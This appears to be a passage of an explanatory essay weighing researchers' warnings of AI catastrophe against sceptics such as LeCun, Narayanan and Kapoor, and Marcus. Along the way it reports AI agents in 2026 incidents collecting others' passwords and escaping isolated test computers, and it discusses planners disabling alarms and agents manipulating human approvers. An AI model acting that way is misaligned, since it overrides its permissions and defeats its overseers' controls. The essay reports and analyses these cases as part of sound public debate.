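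The researchers who stay are not a representative group either, because those who found the work intolerable have already left. Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 researchers are very worried and ten of those 40 resign. The share of the company's researchers who are very worried then falls from 40% to 33%, although nobody has changed their mind. Many who stay also own equity that a slowdown could make less valuable, which gives them a reason to find the danger tolerable.

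Private conversations have the same problem. Coxon told TIME that he had discussed his decision with "many" colleagues and found broad agreement that the industry's course carried significant risks. But colleagues who talk at length with someone about to resign over safety are more likely to be worried than those who don't.

Alexander argues that people inside the companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders or former employees. He can now cite AI Impacts' 2024 survey results, which are newer than the 2023 figures. More than half of the 1,580 researchers who took part, mostly academics, put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. This shows that researchers can have such fears without working at a frontier developer, but the survey does not measure opinion inside the companies, and the former employees he names became known for warning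 about AI.

An anonymous survey could give much better evidence if it put the AI Impacts question to every technical employee at each company and to everyone who had left in the past two years. It would need a high response rate, and an outside organisation would have to run it so that managers never saw individual answers. It could also ask former employees why they left and current ones what would make them leave, which would show how many had stayed because they thought the danger was small and how many because they thought leaving would make it worse.

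## Why do other researchers reject the alarm?

Critics of the alarm make two kinds of objection, and many make both. The first is that the warnings are mistaken, because today's models are too limited, society changes too slowly or ordinary safeguards are good enough. The second is that the warnings serve an interest, by impressing investors, shaping the law or diverting attention from harm that AI already does. But a researcher's motives don't determine whether a warning is correct, so judging the danger still requires evidence about the danger itself.

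### LeCun: language models are a dead end

Yann LeCun is the only one of the three 2018 Turing Award winners who is not deeply worried. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now has his own company, AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

LeCun thinks that language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, have narrow limits. In a January 2026 interview summarised by NYU (2026), he warned that the industry's focus on them could stall the development of genuinely intelligent machines. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a Paris talk in which he said such machines would need a model of how the world works, learned from sources such as video, along with consistent memory, planning and reasoning. In a debate that The Decoder reported, he called doomsday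 scenarios exaggerated. In his view, a system is dangerous only if it becomes autonomous, and language models cannot truly plan.

LeCun also thinks that the successors to today's language models can be safe by design. Developers now train a finished language model to behave well, which gives it good tendencies but no guarantees. LeCun would build a system that predicts the results of its possible actions, then chooses the one that best achieves its objective without breaking fixed rules. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot must stay at least a metre from people. If it predicts that a four-minute route will pass 30 centimetres from a patient and a five-minute route will pass 1.5 metres away, it will take the slower route. It will check the rule again before every trip.

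The check fails if the prediction is wrong or the rule misses a danger. A rule about distance, for example, does not protect a patient whose oxygen tube the robot runs over. LeCun's design would also produce the kind of machine that the argument for loss of control describes. A system that models the world and searches for the best plan is more likely than a chatbot to discover that disabling an alarm would help it reach its goal.

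Yann LeCun argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, agrees that there is no evidence for a desire for power or survival in intelligence itself. This is a fair reply to the fear of vengeful robots seen in films, but it does not address researchers' argument that a system would gather resources because they help with almost any task. During the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI's agents collected other people's passwords when they were only trying to pass a test.

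Language models' new proofs in 2026 have weakened LeCun's claim about the models' limits, since such proofs take long chains of reasoning. He may still be right that these models will never handle the physical world well. But a model does not need physical skills to design its successor, and the companies' own staff fear automated research most.

### Narayanan and Kapoor: AI as a normal technology

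Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may become far more capable but still expect people to remain in control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades.

These researchers distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process of people adopting those products and reorganising their work. Different things limit how fast each stage can happen. A model might learn to read medical scans in a few months, but a hospital cannot use it until somebody has turned it into a product, regulators have approved it and the radiologists have changed how they work, which could take years. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides add that tests of a model do not show whether the product will be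 useful.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarize their thesis as the claim that AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. They argue that society therefore has many chances to intervene. They think this would hold even if AI began improving itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system and a better design would not remove them.

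Suppose a company lets an agent pay its invoices, but the bank caps each payment at $10,000 and a manager must approve anything above $2,000. A smarter agent would face the same limits, so the company doesn't have to outthink the agent to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI in such ways to make up more and more of human work.

Researchers who reject the alarm have some evidence that predicting AI's abilities is not enough to predict its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of AI's development up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say he got the social effects largely wrong, as he has conceded. They also point out that AI manipulation of elections, which many people had expected soon, had not materialised by September 2025. Chatbots' harmful effects on some users' mental health, however, surprised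 almost everyone.

The Hugging Face breach is a problem for the claim that risks arise at deployment, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that connecting a model to tools and letting it run is already a kind of deployment. That is reasonable, but it means harm can begin inside a developer's laboratory, before any regulator or customer can intervene. AI companies are also the quickest to adopt their own products, since they can give a new model to their researchers the day it is finished, whereas a hospital may take ten years to change its practices.

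External limits can fail as well. The invoice agent might talk the manager into approving a payment, or find a flaw in the bank's software, much as OpenAI's agents found a way to get online. People can also remove the limits. If a rival saves money by doing without the manager, the company will feel pressure to do the same.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI a normal technology. The logic is sound, since a slow start could still lead to a very unusual outcome, but the reply doesn't show that it will.

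Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome but give no probabilities, so someone could accept their median and still think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, as the typical respondent to AI Impacts' surveys does. The practical dispute is therefore about what to do under uncertainty. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, with inequality among the likely results. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harms it cannot predict. This is good advice for harms that people survive, but it does not address the risk of extinction.

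Narayanan has not abandoned the view since the summer's incidents. He defended it on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) in October.

### Security specialists: a familiar kind of failure

LeCun blames the incidents of 2026 on the companies. He told Forlini that the agents did exactly what their developers had asked, but that the isolated test computers were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks many AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity, and he called the incidents "totally preventable".

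Some security professionals hold a milder version of this view. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents. He said that if the immediate problem is agents touching systems they should not, better security practice may be the easier place to start. That means isolating test computers properly, giving agents only the access they need, and having somebody read the alerts.

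The Hugging Face breach partly supports LeCun, since ordinary cybersecurity monitoring eventually exposed it and proper isolation would have prevented it. But his statement that the agents did what they had been asked is too generous, because OpenAI had meant them to work separately and offline.

Anthropic changed its emphasis in the same direction. Hall reports that in July the company described its own break-ins as failures of operations more than of alignment. In September it stressed the models' recklessness. Both descriptions can be true, since a break-in takes both an operational lapse and a model willing to exploit it.

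Existing defences also assume human attackers, who get tired. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne warned Hall about 10,000 agents working out together how to get past those defences. If each attempt on a system has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a person making 20 attempts a day would need about 137 years to make a million attempts. Ten thousand agents making 100 attempts each would reach that total in one campaign, with a 63% chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

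Dinaburg declined to predict the future and does not claim that good security will be enough for future systems. He said that alignment looks much harder to work on than his own subject. His view is mainly about where to begin, so Coxon could accept it and still be just as worried. In August, more than 100 organisations, including Trail of Bits, HackerOne and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for collective action on cyberdefence.

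### Which sceptical claims survived 2026?

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) sympathises with the sceptics but thinks some of their claims are no longer respectable, including confident predictions that deep learning is about to "hit a wall" and the idea that language models are only fancy autocomplete. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 justify his view. Philosophers can still argue about whether a model *understands* a theorem it has proved, but it can clearly do work that some sceptics said was beyond it.

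Cautious forecasters have done badly on capabilities too. In a 2022 tournament, Williams writes, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. He also cites METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that models can complete half the time, with length defined as the time the tasks take skilled people. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. If a model can manage one-hour tasks now, in a year it would manage tasks of just over three hours at the older rate, or about eleven hours at the newer one.

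The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about when superintelligence might arrive. Earlier in 2026 he would have put it at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. But progress in mathematics may not carry over to other fields, because training improves easily measured skills fastest, and no program can check whether a model's business plan or research question was a poor one.

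Epoch AI tested this weakness in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

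The 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores supports Narayanan's point that benchmarks are a poor guide to usefulness. The experiment is less reassuring about the future, because a model that scores 82% today may pass next year, and an AI company could get a lot of research from a model that still needs supervision.

Ege Erdil, another researcher who expects slower progress, debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. By the end of 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Yet Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought that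 society needed a plan in either case. A 20% chance is high enough that, on this point, Erdil's forecast leads to much the same policy as Kokotajlo's.

Other sceptics think the necessary ideas are missing. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist and writer Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or whether it is possible, and that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s, but the idea's age is not evidence for or against it. Epoch AI's finding that models mostly failed to invent new training methods gives Newport some support, though the evidence that AI has already sped up research at Anthropic counts against his view.

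The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) raises a further objection that has little to do with how fast AI improves. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he presumes that machines will eventually become superintelligent, but he has never seen a convincing account of how one with a motive would kill *every* human being. He thinks people who predict it underestimate humanity and know very little about war.

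One reply to Marcus's demand for a mechanism is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which move will beat them. That is true, but the champion has a record of past games that anyone can look up, and no superintelligence does. Marcus has therefore found a real gap in the case for extinction. The gap is smaller in the case for loss of control, since people could lose power permanently without dying out.

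Williams concludes that the good sceptical arguments concern speed and scale. They suggest that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and the effects more gradual than alarmed researchers expect. He knows of none that is conclusive, so sceptics have to accept that the alarmed researchers might be right.

### Is the alarm a form of marketing?

A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. The Wire Science adds that warning about a hypothetical threat costs AI's builders far less than repairing the harm they already cause.

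The critics disagree about whether the marketing works. Marcus writes that every time somebody screams that AI will kill everyone, investors "toss in billions more", and that a decade of such talk has made the frontier developers richer and more powerful. LeCun told Forlini that such talk was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", because it terrifies the public. Both could be right, since an investor may see a promise of power in a warning that frightens a parent. Marcus does not compare investment before and after such warnings, and booming sales could also help explain it.

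There is better evidence on sincerity, and most of it counts against the charge. Marcus himself thinks that people at some of the companies believe what they say. He reproduces a post in which Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt and said that executives express more fear in private than to the press. Coxon's word alone would be weak evidence, but it fits the emails from Musk's lawsuit, in which OpenAI's founders worried about an "AGI dictatorship" in 2017, when they had no chatbot to sell. Forlini also cites a Financial Times report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress.

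Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity, which is evidence that he believes his warnings. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, notes that this also protects him from the charge of profiting from what he condemns. But the same article quotes journalists who criticised him for offering no documents or specific examples of negligence.

The warnings also come from people outside AI companies. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell all signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, Russell also warned that inflated expectations could end in a crash like that of the dot-com companies, which would be a strange warning from someone trying to promote AI. Academics can have their own interests, and Bengio is raising money for LawZero. But it is hard to see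 how a desire to sell chatbots could explain the warnings by Turing and Wiener, who died decades before chatbots became commercial products.

### Do the companies want rules that protect them?

The other charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Established companies can gain from expensive safety rules if newcomers cannot afford them. A $5 million annual audit would use 0.05% of the revenue of a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. Leaders of a large company might exaggerate the danger to get a law that drives out smaller competitors.

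If this were the main purpose, the companies should have welcomed costly requirements. But the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of resisting one of the most important, mandatory outside audits, and Axios names Massachusetts as one of the states involved. Bores says this is a familiar pattern, with technology companies saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

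Anthropic's conduct is also mixed. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent, which is hard to prove when nobody can predict what a new model will do. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

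In these cases the companies were trying to make rules lighter, which is poor evidence that they invented the danger to burden their rivals with rules. It is much better evidence for the suspicion that executives want credit for concern and as little outside control as possible. A weak federal law could serve established developers very well if it replaced stricter state laws. New York's law does not look like a trap for start-ups either, since its main duties fall only on developers with large revenues.

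A company may also have honest reasons for opposing a particular audit, such as unqualified auditors or a risk to its secrets. Its draft amendments would help distinguish these reasons from a wish to avoid scrutiny. A company worried about unqualified auditors would propose better qualifications instead of deleting the audit clause, as a company that wanted no scrutiny would.

### Why a motive does not settle the question

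People who profit from a warning may still be right, so it is sensible to check the evidence. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) take this attitude to AI in *The men building AI want us to fear it*. They suspect AI leaders of self-interest but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

Self-interest can make a company's warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it can't make the warning evidence that AI is safe. To use invented percentages, suppose someone gives a serious danger a 10% chance before hearing from the companies. If the companies would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should stay at 10%. If they would warn 90% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it was not, the estimate should rise to about 14%. A warning that costs the speaker a fortune is rarer in both cases but is stronger evidence. If those rates were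 50% and 10%, the estimate should rise to about 36%.

The sceptics have a stake in the debate too, and excluding everyone who has one would leave few experts to listen to. LeCun is building an alternative to the technology he calls a dead end, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a book on their thesis due in 2027. On the other side, Marcus estimates that people who warn of extinction have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars.

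### The harms that are already here

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender object to what the alarmed researchers focus on. Gebru studied the ethics of AI at Google, and Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. In their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, they and two colleagues warned that language models absorb prejudice from their training data, use a great deal of energy and produce fluent text without understanding it. Gebru said Google forced her out during a dispute over the paper, while the company said she had resigned.

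When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", replied that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They named the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted rules on transparency, accountability and labour, and thought the letter's focus on powerful digital minds made those rules harder to get. Talking about machines with their own goals can draw attention away from the people responsible for a harm, such as those who buy or profit from a biased program that rejects tenants.

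After the results of 2026, the image of a parrot no longer describes what models can do. Those results do not affect the complaint about present harms, because a model that can prove theorems can still treat a job applicant unfairly. Rejecting superintelligence also does not mean rejecting regulation. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against drastic measures does not apply to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or damage to the environment.

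The accusation that talk of extinction crowds out other subjects has returned since Coxon's resignation. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public and political discussion of AI that September, and said this happens at least once a year.

### An experiment on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim. They registered their plans in advance and ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. All then said how much various dangers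 worried them.

The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants were much more concerned about these problems than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. The experiments were large enough that a large drop in concern about these problems would have been hard to miss. If two groups had 3,000 people each (an assumed figure), chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 2.5 percentage points between them.

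In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* reduce alertness to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further and says that the common claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiment does not support that broad a claim. It measured what members of the public said after reading a few headlines, and people can tell a survey that they are very worried about one thing without reporting less worry about another.

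Gebru and Bender's objection is mostly about limited resources, such as space on a newspaper's front page or a legislative committee's time. If a committee has ten days for AI in a year and spends seven on extinction, only three are left for AI in housing, policing and work, even if every member cares as much about those as before. Hoes and Gilardi did not study legislators, editors or the foundations that pay for research. They also could not test the effect of years of repeated warnings, or of a month like September 2026. Counting committee hearings, grants and news stories on each subject before and after a famous warning would test the objection more directly. Sorting them by subject would still take care, because the Hugging Face breach, for example, was both a present harm and a sign of a future one.

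Campaigners who fear extinction have their own reason to keep talking about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and found that concern rises more when the messages are about things close to people's lives, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. They thought messages about extinction had not led to lasting public engagement. Their study came out ten months before Coxon's post, and it is too early to know whether the attention he attracted will last any longer.
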